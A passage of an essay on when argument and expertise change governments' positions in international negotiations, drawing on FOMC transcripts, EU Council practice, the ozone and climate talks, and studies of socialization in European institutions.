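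The best natural experiment comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff had long recorded the meetings to help write the minutes, but members did not know that anyone kept transcripts. They found out in 1993, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish past and future transcripts after about five years, although its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would lead to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Scholars can therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that their words would be published.

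Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. Their summary for VoxEU adds that fewer members spoke against a proposal and then voted for it. Prepared statements replaced off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions. Madison would have predicted that fewer members would object and then vote in favour, since those who do may have heard a good answer to their objection. They may also just have seen that they were going to lose.

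Hansen, McMahon and Prat give a more favourable account in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They used software to sort speech by topic, and compared newer members, who still had a reputation to make, with experienced ones. After 1993 the newer members came better prepared, with more figures and a wider range of topics. But when the committee discussed what to do, they asked fewer questions and kept closer to the chairman's agenda. The final version, published in 2018, measured whose topics colleagues later took up. The results suggested that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

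The two studies are compatible. Publication seems to have improved the arguments that members brought to the meeting but made members less ready to respond to each other's. This second effect may matter more for persuading governments than it did at the Federal Reserve, where committee members served one institution with a common goal and had no instructions from a capital. The transcripts also leave out anything members said to each other before the meeting, and members had more reason to talk beforehand once the meeting was on record.

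The EU's ministers did something like this over lunch. The Council made public access to its documents the general rule in 2001, and since 2009 it has broadcast its debates on laws live. At a working lunch, each country has one person at the table, and nobody takes minutes or circulates papers. In a draft of her study, Kleine counted 790 meal breaks in the records of 2,270 Council sessions between 1990 and 2018. The share of sessions with a break rose around 1995, 2000 and 2005. At these meals, foreign ministers often talked about the Middle East, and finance ministers about trade and tax. In the version she published with Samuel Huntington in 2024, breaks were also more common where ministers had reason to fear Eurosceptic opposition at home.

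New members joined in 1995 and 2004, so ministers may have wanted to avoid crowded meetings as much as cameras. One official compared a Council meeting to Brussels's central station at rush hour. The records also include only the lunches that officials thought worth reporting. When all meetings were secret, officials had little reason to note what ministers discussed at lunch, although they told Kleine that their reporting practice had not changed.

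Ministers' preference for private lunches doesn't show that they persuade each other there. In 2013 the agriculture ministers broke off a public session on farm policy for lunch. When they came back, the chair announced a compromise without saying who had given up what, which sounds as if they had traded concessions rather than persuaded each other.

Evidence from the Council's public sessions gives some support to each side. *Contestation and Responsiveness in EU Council Deliberations* used video of finance ministers' debates from 2010 to 2015 and found that governments' positions partly followed public opinion at home. This could be the posturing that Stasavage feared, or ministers may have been representing their voters. The LSE article reports that a government chairing the Council can sometimes use publicity to make others drop self-interested arguments. It describes the change as insincere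 but useful for reaching a decision, as Elster would expect.

### What insulation costs

Groupthink, which Checkel warned about, is a particular risk when organisers pick a small private group for its members' expertise and openness. Elster cites work by Scott Page showing that, under certain conditions, a diverse group solves problems better than a more able but uniform one. The working party on nationality, which discussed how states should treat immigrants, was made up of officials and lawyers who mostly had similar leanings. They may have been right, but none of them had much reason to look for flaws in their shared view.

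Closed meetings can also harm states that are not in the room. The World Trade Organization encourages the two sides in a dispute to settle in private before a panel rules. Private talks make a settlement more likely, but *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* uses trade flows for the disputed products to argue that they also let the two sides strike deals at the expense of other countries. Those deals come from bargaining rather than persuasion, but private persuasion can do similar harm if two governments sincerely convince each other that a third should bear the burden.

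When a closed meeting persuades negotiators, voters and parliaments at home have not heard the argument. In 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which EU governments had negotiated largely among themselves, and the shock helped push the Council of the EU towards openness. Nearly forty states ratified the Strasbourg treaty on minorities, which came out of five years of bargaining, but only about twenty ratified the one on nationality. Italy, whose expert was among the most persuasive members of the nationality committee, signed that treaty in 1997 and had still not ratified it 25 years later. Convincing a few experts in Strasbourg evidently did little to convince parliaments, although much of the difference in ratifications has other causes, since countries hoping to join the EU were under pressure to protect their minorities.

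In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys uses the Belgian constitutional negotiations of 2010 and 2011 to argue that publicity is justified even where it makes the discussion worse. On this view, the public has a claim to know even if secrecy produces better agreements. Someone who accepts this might still let a committee think in private at first, provided it has to explain itself afterwards.

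### When each claim holds

Privacy seems to help when officials have not yet committed themselves and have some freedom to depart from their instructions. A group small enough for people to answer each other also helps. Privacy does much less once the public has taken sides, because delegates know they will have to defend the result at home. If Naurin is right, high stakes also limit its effect, even when the public is paying no attention. The evidence that privacy changes minds is thin. The Strasbourg study identifies at least two people who changed their minds, and the research on the Federal Reserve measures how people talk, so we can only guess at what they believe.

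Publicity restrains governments when the audience wants impartial reasons and the speaker cares what the audience thinks. These conditions are easy to miss because "the public" can mean very different people. A minister explaining himself to other countries' delegates and journalists may look for a principle they all accept, but with his own voters he may do better by insisting on the national interest. Elster's argument applies to the first audience and Stasavage's to the second. A televised debate between governments usually reaches both.

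Governments can get some of the benefits of both closed and open meetings by using one after the other. Naurin has suggested that closed committees work out proposals and open meetings debate and vote on them. Kleine proposes that citizens should ask for the reasons behind a proposal instead of a transcript of the talks. The International Criminal Court's supporters did something similar when they went through the draft with officials at regional conferences before governments stated their positions in Rome. But governments can invent the published reasons afterwards. If the agriculture ministers of 2013 had issued a statement of principle after lunch, outsiders could not have told whether it had anything to do with the deal.

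## Which speakers do governments believe?

Checkel's interviewees in Strasbourg credited the Swiss, Italian and Austrian representatives with changing others' views. The three may have known more than their colleagues, had less at stake, seemed more like members of the same group, or been pleasant to work with. Scholars often call any of these qualities "credibility" or "authority". Checkel's third condition, that the speaker be an authoritative member of a group the listener belongs to or wants to join, combines at least two of them.

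### Four reasons to believe someone

Expertise and impartiality determine how much a listener can learn from a statement. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a chemical is dangerous, and an adviser tells her that it is. If he has no stake in the answer and is right nine times in ten about dangerous and safe chemicals alike, she should raise her estimate to:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

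Another adviser recognises dangerous chemicals just as reliably, but he sells a substitute and so also raises the alarm about 60% of the safe ones. After his warning her estimate should be only:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

An amateur with no stake, who is right six times in ten, would also move her to 0.27. In this example, a warning from an expert with a large stake moves her no further than one from an honest amateur. Walsh's theory predicts this, since it requires the speaker both to know more than the listener and to have reason to be honest.

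A rationalist would treat group membership and liking only as clues to the speaker's aims and honesty, but Johnston, who applied social psychology to diplomacy, expects them to have an effect of their own. Membership also gives a speaker particular authority on what the group expects of its members.

The Council of Europe's staff in Ukraine had several of these advantages. They knew citizenship law, and they belonged to an organisation that Ukraine wanted to join. They were not impartial, because their job was to promote the Council's standards. Checkel counts their success as support for his condition about group membership, but Ukrainian officials with little experience of the subject might have listened to any competent lawyer.

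Kelman's experiment on students is better evidence that the distinctions matter, because the attractive speaker's influence depended on the students having him in mind, while the credible speaker's did not. If officials respond the same way, agreement that a likeable speaker wins during the talks may fade once the delegates return to their ministries.

### Reasoning and lecturing

Checkel's fourth condition is that the speaker reasons with the listener instead of lecturing or making demands. This is plausible because people often resent being told what to think, and because a speaker who asks about objections can find out which belief keeps the listener from agreeing.

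The evidence that discussion persuades officials better than lecturing is thin. Checkel's Ukrainian officials described a calm exchange, but his other conditions for persuasion were also present, so it is hard to tell how much the exchange mattered. He also discusses a case that seems to point the other way, Martha Finnemore's research on UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. She found that UNESCO officials "taught" national civil servants, who then did as the agency recommended. Checkel objects that she documents no real exchange between them. If there was none, a recognised authority can sometimes succeed by plain instruction, perhaps because novices accept lectures that experienced officials would resent.

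Checkel also concedes that his theory covers only whether the listener changes his mind, not whether the speaker does. For a follower of Habermas, this leaves out something essential, because a speaker who has ruled out changing his own mind is still lecturing, even if he is polite.

### Liking and meeting in person

Argument alone cannot prove that a speaker is sincere, but personal contact might help. The political scientist Marcus Holmes argued in 2013 that leaders can read each other's intentions better face to face than from letters or reports, partly because the brain simulates the actions and feelings of people it observes. He applied this to the meetings between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Seanon Wong has argued that diplomats also learn about each other's intentions from facial expressions and tone of voice.

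People are poor at spotting lies, however. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed a large number of experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the experiments involved brief encounters with strangers, and leaders who negotiate for days may do better. But Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and came away with the impression of a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

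A leader who correctly judges another's intentions may still not be persuaded by his argument. Gorbachev could have convinced Reagan that he sincerely wanted fewer missiles without convincing him that fewer missiles would be safer.

Experiments with officials have tested the effects of evidence more than those of speakers. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited a random selection of Brazilian mayors to sessions on research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. Learning about the research made a mayor's municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt this cheap and uncontroversial policy. Neither this experiment nor the one Bosetti and colleagues ran in Paris compared a likeable speaker with an unlikeable one, or a fellow official with an outsider. The claim that liking persuades governments therefore rests mainly on research on ordinary people and on diplomats'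 recollections.

### Experts who share a cause

The theory of expertise is much better developed. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, starts from governments that cannot tell what their interests are until somebody explains an unfamiliar technical problem to them. He calls the networks of professionals who can explain such problems epistemic communities. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they hope to see adopted. They can be economists or engineers as well as natural scientists.

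In Haas's account, specialists usually gain influence after a shock makes officials realise how little they understand. The officials turn to them to learn how the problem works and who stands to lose from it, and then work out what they want. Some of the specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, so their view of the problem outlasts the shock. A government that has accepted this view may then press other governments to accept it.

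These experts share a policy goal, so they are not impartial. Haas distinguishes them from lobbyists because they would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their account of the causes, whereas a lobby would continue. This is a good test in principle, but nobody can apply it to a group whose evidence kept getting stronger.

Haas also recognises that politicians may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. In the same collection, John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War found that the experts could agree only on matters outside political controversy. If that holds generally, experts face the same limit as Checkel's committees, which argued well only while few outsiders cared about their subject.

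### The ozone negotiations

The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

When governments began negotiating in December 1986, the idea that CFCs destroy ozone was still a theory. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), his testimony to a US Senate committee, the former chief American negotiator Richard Benedick described how weak the evidence had looked. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and ultraviolet radiation at ground level seemed to have fallen. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica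 was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but no model had predicted this "ozone hole", and most scientists regarded it as an anomaly.

Scientists and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) responded by trying to establish what everyone could agree on. In the early 1980s six bodies, including UNEP, the European Community and the British government, had each commissioned an assessment. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, later told Grundmann that he had noticed industry dwelling on the differences between these assessments (*Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, 2002). He helped replace them with a joint assessment, to which about 150 scientists from various countries contributed.

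The case for acting depended on continued growth in CFC production. At existing emissions, the models showed no global ozone loss for at least twenty years, but if production kept growing, the loss would be serious. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, governments that waited for proof might act too late. UNEP moved the discussion on to remedies in September 1986 with a workshop at Leesburg, in the United States, on controlling CFCs (UNEP, *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop*, 1986).

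The American government had shown little interest in further controls in the early 1980s, but it went into the talks asking for deep cuts. In 1987 some officials tried to reverse this position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. After widespread ridicule, Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls.

The European Community resisted longer. Company executives often sat on its delegations, and Benedick says his team found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. In February 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, thought a cut of 10 to 20% over the next decade was the most negotiators could achieve. In September governments agreed to halve production by about the end of the century.

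Benedick calls science the driving force. He had insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the scientific case, so that opponents could not use the exaggeration against it. But he is also judging his own work. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* reproduces Haas's list of the community's members, which includes Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte, so the group that persuaded the American government was partly made up of American officials.

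Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain the result largely by the interests of DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs. After American companies stopped using CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, producers had too much capacity, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont had already identified substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. A treaty would create that market. It would also bind DuPont's European competitors, which American regulation could not do.

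DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, the month of the Leesburg workshop. The workshop was probably not the cause, because two of the company's scientists had begun reviewing the evidence in June, using models similar to those in the joint assessment. They concluded that continued growth in production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario. DuPont's environmental manager also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first.

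Profit explains the direction of DuPont's move better than its timing. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new reports lowered predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. It changed course only after the ozone hole revived public concern and its own scientists confirmed the danger. Even if its managers cared only about money, they needed the science to anticipate what regulators would do. And although DuPont had good reason to distrust campaigners, it could believe its own scientists, as both Walsh and Checkel would predict.

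European producers were less trusting. They suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted limits only if production could still grow a little. Like the minister in the example, they discounted a warning from someone who might profit from it.

The reasons European governments moved are less certain. Lang himself wrote in 1994 that they might have rethought the risks or responded to the American delegation's efforts to raise public expectations through the media. In April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain American campaigners in Britain. But the German press carried only two reports on the subject in the weeks before the agreement, compared with eight in the *New York Times* alone, so public pressure was probably weak in Germany. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas's own study of the case, suggests that the experts changed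 the circumstances in which everyone else had to decide by winning over the United States and DuPont. The scientists need not have persuaded a government that signed because the largest producer had changed sides.

Some governments never disputed the science. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on that ozone was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution", an objection that chemists could not answer. When governments revised the treaty in 1990, developing countries won a fund to help them pay for the change.

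### The climate panel's neutrality

In the summer of 1987 Benedick recommended a similar international assessment for climate change. Until then a small, largely self-selected group of scientists had been producing the reports, and he thought governments would respect a larger and more varied body more if they sponsored it themselves. Some opponents of environmental rules in the Reagan administration liked the idea because they hoped it would give governments more control over the science, which environmental groups feared. UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988.

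The panel reviews published research and aims to inform policy without recommending any. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later, but it also gives them a chance to weaken the text. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025) describes the approval sessions as struggles over which scientific knowledge counts as relevant to policy.

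Because the panel must stay neutral, it can make only conditional statements. In 1990, scientists working with it calculated that keeping the climate at its present level would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by more than 60%. The panel could report this but could not tell governments to make the cut. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised a cut of about 5%. In 1999, after drafts of a report had leaked, a member of the panel's staff advised its authors to answer journalists with "no comment", because anything more might look like personal bias.

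Grundmann thinks this caution backfired. Rowland had campaigned openly for a ban on CFCs. Many colleagues considered him an extremist in the 1970s, but the ozone hole made him more credible. On climate, the scientists kept to their agreed text, and industry-funded sceptics had the American media largely to themselves. Benedick draws nearly the opposite lesson. He blames environmental groups for exaggerating the danger after the hot summer of 1988, and says the exaggeration provoked a reaction from industry and left the public indifferent when disaster did not follow.

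Grundmann's figures do not fit his explanation very well. He attributes American reluctance to a lack of media attention, but around the Kyoto conference the *New York Times* published 53 pieces on the greenhouse effect, compared with 50 in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and 55 in the *Financial Times*. The Senate still refused to accept the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe had a simpler explanation. A few large producers stood to gain from the CFC treaty and its costs were spread thinly among users, whereas the costs of cutting greenhouse gases would fall heavily on particular industries.

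By the time governments met in The Hague in November 2000, most accepted that human activity was warming the earth. The authority of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had helped to persuade them. The talks failed because governments disagreed about how countries should be allowed to meet their emissions targets. That dispute was about money and fairness, and the panel, being neutral, could not take sides.

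In *The Opposite of Learning*, Depledge (2006) calls a negotiation "ossified" when it can no longer take in new information, let ideas circulate or build trust, and she finds signs of this in the climate talks. The causes included the division between rich and poor countries, the rules for making decisions, and deliberate obstruction. In a shorter follow-up, *Averting Ossification in MEAs* (2006), she adds that delegates who had negotiated for years may have come to care more about smooth procedure than about results. Mistrust between developing and industrialised countries had hardly lessened despite repeated contact, which ought to help people like and understand each other.

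Depledge's remedies include informal meetings, speakers from outside government and new vocabulary. Under "joint implementation", for example, a rich country would pay for emission cuts abroad and count them as its own. Before Kyoto, developing countries disliked the term so much that governments could not discuss it. They later accepted much the same idea as the "clean development mechanism". Perhaps the new version answered some of their objections, but it also helped that nobody had spent years opposing it. The talks eventually made progress again after Depledge's diagnosis, leading to the Paris Agreement of 2015.

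### Is authority just power?

A critic could accept all this and still deny that experts persuade anyone, since an official who cannot follow stratospheric chemistry accepts the conclusion because of who states it. Experts also decide which options look realistic before ministers see them. Haas writes that control over knowledge is a dimension of power, and he describes the ozone community's methods as ranging from persuading individuals to capturing the channels through which governments make decisions. A scientist who gets his way because he runs the office that drafts the policy hardly needs anyone to believe him. Haas says his approach concerns the influence of experts, not whether their advice is correct, so it cannot answer the critic by itself.

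One reply is that deferring to an expert can be a reasoned decision. The minister in the example moved from 0.2 to 0.69 without understanding any chemistry, and she was right to, provided she had good grounds for thinking the adviser reliable and disinterested. It would be different if she had agreed out of fear for her career. The two cases look alike at the time, but if the adviser's predictions began to fail, only a minister who had trusted his judgement would stop listening to him.

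The ozone record suggests that the evidence mattered apart from the prestige of whoever presented it. The National Academy of Sciences had as much prestige in 1983 as in 1979, but when its estimates of ozone loss fell, the pressure for regulation eased. This is suggestive at best, because the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, had taken office in between. DuPont's review is stronger evidence, because the company had the expertise to check the claim that one of its most successful products depleted ozone, and no prior wish for that claim to be true.

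Another reply is Risse's view, reported in *In Search of Reasoned Consensus* (Nikolic 2014), that argument is probably at work when weak parties, such as campaign groups, change the position of powerful ones. Rowland and Molina fit this description in the 1970s, when they had little backing except a paper in *Nature*. By 1987 the American government was sending scientists abroad to make its case, and a European official who gave way to them might have been responding to the chemistry or to American power.

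## How often does argument change outcomes across many negotiations?

No one has a reliable figure for how often argument changes the result of a negotiation. The ozone talks and the criminal court are at most one example each, and scholars studied them partly because their results were surprising. A general answer requires comparing many negotiations or tracking the views of many officials. Researchers have tried both, and their findings are more modest than the famous cases suggest.

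### Seven negotiations, eight hypotheses

Ulbert and colleagues asked the same questions about several negotiations, which they chose to differ in two ways. Some took place under established treaties and procedures, while others began with few agreed rules. Some were mainly about regulatory issues, where governments need a common rule for a shared problem, such as whether to ban a weapon. Others were mainly about distributive issues, where governments decide who gets or pays how much.

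| | Mainly regulatory | Mainly distributive |
|---|---|---|
| Many agreed rules | Child labour; reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | EU limits on greenhouse gases; later climate talks |
| Few agreed rules | Land mines; International Criminal Court | UN Conference on Trade and Development; early climate talks |

The researchers compared what the same government said at different stages. They looked for changes that neither power nor outside events could explain, such as when the strongest governments had opposed the result, or when a delegate openly conceded a point and then changed position. They used these comparisons to judge eight hypotheses about when arguing works.

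| Hypothesis | Verdict | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing has more effect where there are many agreed rules | Confirmed in general | Active campaigners and experts can make up for missing rules |
| Democracies argue more, and bargain less, with each other than with other states | Undecided | Negotiators from democracies did not seem to be better at persuading |
| Private meetings help when there are few positions and they are fixed | Undecided | They helped some stalled talks, but achieved little on the criminal court |
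| Arguing has more effect when more liberal democracies are among the speakers and audiences | Undecided | Public debate helped when speakers needed an audience's consent and did not know its views |
| Arguing works better on regulatory than on distributive issues | Rejected | Governments also argue about what a fair division would be |
| Governments are easier to persuade when they are uncertain | Not confirmed | Uncertainty was neither necessary nor sufficient |
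| Neutral, knowledgeable or morally respected speakers persuade better | Confirmed | They also have to be consistent |
| Arguments persuade better when they fit what listeners already accept | Confirmed | Speakers can create the fit by redescribing the issue |

The evidence that agreed rules help argument succeed is weaker than it looks. Ulbert and colleagues name child labour, land mines and the criminal court as negotiations in which argument changed what important governments wanted, but two of the three began with few agreed rules. Rules also seem to have worked partly by limiting what delegates could say. At a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a diplomat from a nuclear-armed state lost his case when he appeared to question the treaty's commitment to disarmament, though he may have been no more convinced of that commitment afterwards.

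The result on uncertainty fits poorly with Checkel's first condition for persuasion, a new and uncertain situation. Ulbert and colleagues found that in the three successful cases, a new account of the problem changed views that were already established. Uncertain governments did turn to experts, but sometimes commissioned studies to put off a decision.

Child labour is the clearest example. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work and employment, had long treated child labour as a result of underdevelopment, which gave poor countries a reason to put off acting until they were richer. The agency's staff then argued that child labour also kept countries poor. A government that cared only about development now had a reason to act, and in 1999 the agency's members adopted a treaty against the worst forms of child labour.

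The same treaty involved pressure too. The American delegation pressed other delegations to accept different wording on child soldiers, and one of its members explained that the Senate might otherwise reject the whole treaty. So argument may have helped get governments to agree on a treaty, while American pressure affected one of its most sensitive clauses.

A study by the International Committee of the Red Cross found that land mines had only modest military value and severely damaged the countries where armies laid them. Officials who had seen a conflict between security and humanitarian law could now think that they would lose little security by giving mines up. Supporters of a ban also moved the talks to a new forum where campaigners had access and opponents could not block agreement. Changing the forum changes who has to agree, which is different from persuading them. The United States,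 Russia and China have stayed outside the resulting treaty.

In both cases, governments still wanted development and security, but they had new reasons to think that a ban would do them little harm or even help. Ulbert and colleagues describe the results as changes in preferences, though perhaps only their preferences over strategies changed.

The two confirmed hypotheses about speakers and arguments are plausible but hard to test after the talks. People who are asked which speakers were credible may name those whose arguments prevailed, and a researcher can nearly always find some earlier belief that a successful argument fitted. A stricter test would be to rate the speakers' credibility and the arguments' fit with existing beliefs before the talks, then see which speakers and arguments succeeded.

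### Can governments argue about who pays?

Intuitively, argument suits regulatory issues better. Two governments can both gain from a common safety standard, but when they divide a fixed sum, one's gain is the other's loss. Ulbert and colleagues reply that governments first need a principle for dividing the sum. Suppose two countries, one with 10 million people and the other with 40 million, each emit 100 million tonnes of a gas and want to halve their combined emissions. If each cuts by the same percentage, both may emit 50 million tonnes. If each person gets an equal share, the smaller country may emit 20 million tonnes and the larger one 80 million.

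No measurement can show which division is fair, so the governments have to appeal to norms. Ulbert and colleagues think a mere compromise over the principle would fail as soon as somebody applied it. They also point out that whether an issue looks regulatory or distributive depends partly on how people describe it. On this view, bargaining dominates a stage of most negotiations, but argument can be useful on any kind of issue.

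This is a good objection to a sharp division between regulatory and distributive issues, but it does not show that argument succeeds equally well on both. All three of the project's clear successes were mainly regulatory. In the climate talks, the main distributive case, governments failed to reach a reasoned consensus on fairness, and Ulbert and colleagues blame this failure for repeated deadlock. The case may show that governments needed to agree on fairness, but arguing did not produce that agreement.

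It is also unclear whether governments always need to agree on what is fair. In the Kyoto Protocol, they settled on targets for industrialised countries ranging from an 8% cut in emissions to a 10% increase, without a common formula or an agreed principle of fairness. The United States never ratified the agreement and Canada later withdrew, so perhaps the lack of a shared principle did matter. But both countries also faced high costs, which would have made any principle that required large cuts unpopular.

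### Gaps in the evidence

The evidence on distributive issues is especially thin because the researchers dropped the EU emissions case when they could not collect enough data. They still cite that case when they reject the hypothesis about regulatory issues. The UN Conference on Trade and Development was in the research design but plays no part in the reported results. The argument therefore depends mostly on the climate talks.

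The researchers acknowledge other problems. They had written records of the discussions in only four of the eight cases, counting the early and later climate talks separately, and could observe only the climate talks and the Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews in person. Many negotiators they interviewed had trouble remembering which arguments people had used. Delegates often settled difficult passages behind closed doors, and the researchers usually could not tell whether they had done so by arguing or bargaining. Funding also ran out after the first period, so some case studies went less far than planned.

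The project does not independently support the claim that argument helped create the criminal court, because Deitelhoff carried out that case study. Müller and Risse had also defended the importance of arguing for a decade before they directed the research, though it counts in their favour that they reported the failure of several of their hypotheses. The project can show only that argument probably mattered in some negotiations. It cannot give a success rate, because its cases were not a random sample of all negotiations.

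### Do international institutions change the people inside them?

Another way to look for persuasion is to study officials who spend years in an international body. In 2005 the journal *International Organization* published a collection on whether European institutions had changed what such officials wanted. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, set out three ways this could happen: officials might adapt to gain rewards (strategic calculation), act as their position seemed to require (role playing), or be convinced by argument (normative suasion).

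The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, should be a favourable place to find such changes, because it chooses its own staff, requires them to put European interests above national ones, and can employ them for their whole careers. For *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, Hooghe (2005) surveyed its most senior permanent officials in 1996 and 2002 and received 198 responses. She asked whether member states should be the central pillars of the EU and whether the Commission should become its government. She combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with 7 showing the strongest support for European authority.

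Officials scored only 0.014 points higher for each additional year in the Commission, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At that rate, as Hooghe points out, an official would need 71 years to move from a neutral 4 to a mildly favourable 5. Nationality mattered far more. An official from the most federal country in the survey would score about 1.9 points higher than an otherwise similar official from the least federal. People who grew up with power divided between levels of government apparently found it easier to accept another level.

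By contrast, support among the 78 officials who had joined before they were 30 rose by 0.077 points a year, so moving from 4 to 5 would take about 13 years. This fits Checkel's condition about novices, since young recruits have fewer settled beliefs. But Hooghe found no sign that people changed faster in their first years at the Commission, when everything was new to them. Recently appointed officials told her they had mostly been trying to work out how the Commission worked. A new situation may make people look for information without making them readier to change their values.

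What officials had at stake also mattered. In the 1996 survey, measures of self-interest explained about 9% of the variation in support for European authority, but 32% in views on keeping national influence out of the Commission. National influence affected promotions because governments had informal quotas of senior posts. The pattern had largely disappeared by 2002, after a scandal brought down the Commission's leadership and its personnel rules changed. The 1996 result resembles Naurin's finding that officials argue more when less is at stake.

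Comparing people with different lengths of service is an imperfect way to measure change. Someone who joined in 1970 may differ from someone who joined in 1990 because they belong to different generations, and those who lost faith in the Commission may have left. In *Do International Institutions Matter?*, Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this by following the same people over time. They matched 165 respondents across two anonymous surveys of Commission staff, from 2008 and 2014, using characteristics such as age, nationality, education, department and year of entry.

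Most of these officials had hardly changed their views. Support for European authority rose by 0.16 points on a five-point scale among those whose departments had stayed intact, and fell by the same amount among those whose departments the Commission had reorganised. Murdoch and colleagues infer, with qualifications, that working in a stable institution gradually changes attitudes and that disruption can reverse the change.

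There is a simpler explanation for part of the result. One of the two survey questions asked whether the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, should become the government of the EU. The College had imposed the reorganisations with little consultation, and many people in the departments it split up saw the move as hostile. They may have become less keen to be governed by the people responsible. Murdoch and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether argument caused any of the changes they found, and they suspect role playing or imitation was more important.

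The studies in the 2005 collection had mixed results. Alexandra Gheciu, who studied NATO's work with former communist countries, and Jeffrey Lewis, who studied the committee of EU ambassadors, found more evidence that institutions change people. Hooghe and Jan Beyers, who studied national officials in the Council's working groups, found that people were influenced mostly by their home countries. Zürn and Checkel (2005), in *Getting Socialized to Build Bridges*, reinterpreted each study from both rationalist and constructivist perspectives. They concluded that rational choice had "much to contribute", and that the effects of European institutions were often weak and secondary to national politics. This was a significant concession from Checkel, who had done more than most to make the case for persuasion.

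Johnston's *Conclusions and Extensions* (2005), in the same collection, warned against treating calculated behaviour as evidence that nobody had been persuaded. A true believer may be more calculating than anyone else because he badly wants to succeed. An official who has become convinced that a minority deserves its own schools might trade votes and make threats to get them. A rationalist account could therefore explain his tactics correctly without explaining how he came to want the schools.

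These studies are about loyalty and political principle, which are among the hardest things to change in an adult. Their results suggest that even years of contact rarely change an official's basic aims. They provide much less evidence about whether a good argument can change that official's view of the military value of land mines.

### Persuasion compared with the offer of membership

The political scientist Judith Kelley's *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004) provides the most direct comparison of argument and incentives. It examines how European organisations tried to influence policy on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania after communism. The organisations sometimes relied on persuasion and social pressure alone, and sometimes also told a country that it could not join unless it changed a particular law.

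Kelley found that persuasion and social pressure seldom changed policy when organisations used them alone. When these methods did change policy, the effect was moderate and domestic opposition was usually low. Making membership conditional worked much better, even against strong opposition. Advice from international officials still often influenced the content of the new laws, so incentives seem to have given governments a reason to act, and discussion seems to have helped them decide what to do.

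This adds to the doubts about Checkel's Ukrainian case, because Ukraine wanted to join the organisation that was advising it. But its officials faced little organised opposition, and Kelley would expect persuasion to have the best chance in roughly those conditions.

Her results are harder to apply outside Europe. Few negotiators can offer anything as valuable as EU membership, so they must often choose between argument and a much weaker incentive. Her cases also concern domestic laws that nationalist parties cared about deeply. Persuasion might do better on a technical question, or with a government that has not yet promised its voters anything on the issue.

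### The negotiations that scholars leave out

Most well-known studies of persuasion are about talks that produced a treaty. This can make argument look powerful even if it has no effect. Suppose that governments hold 100 negotiations, 40 of which produce a treaty, and that a respected expert body argues for agreement in 36 of the 40 successes and 54 of the 60 failures. A researcher who looks only at the treaties finds the experts in 36 of 40 cases and concludes that they were important. But the chance of a treaty was 40% whether the experts took part (36 out of 90) or not (4 out of 10).

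The example is invented, but the problem is real because negotiators give reasons in nearly all talks. Ulbert and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing cases according to the rules and the type of issue, and they did not treat the signing of a treaty as evidence of persuasion. But within each case they looked for "critical junctures", meaning crises and surprising developments. Argument may well look more important at those moments than in the months of routine discussion around them.

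Studying failed talks would be a useful check. Governments abandoned the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in 1998 after several years of work, and the talks on a forest treaty before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro produced only a non-binding statement. A researcher could ask whether these negotiations lacked credible speakers and fitting arguments, or had both and still failed. Depledge's work on the stalled climate talks is one of the few studies that starts from failure.

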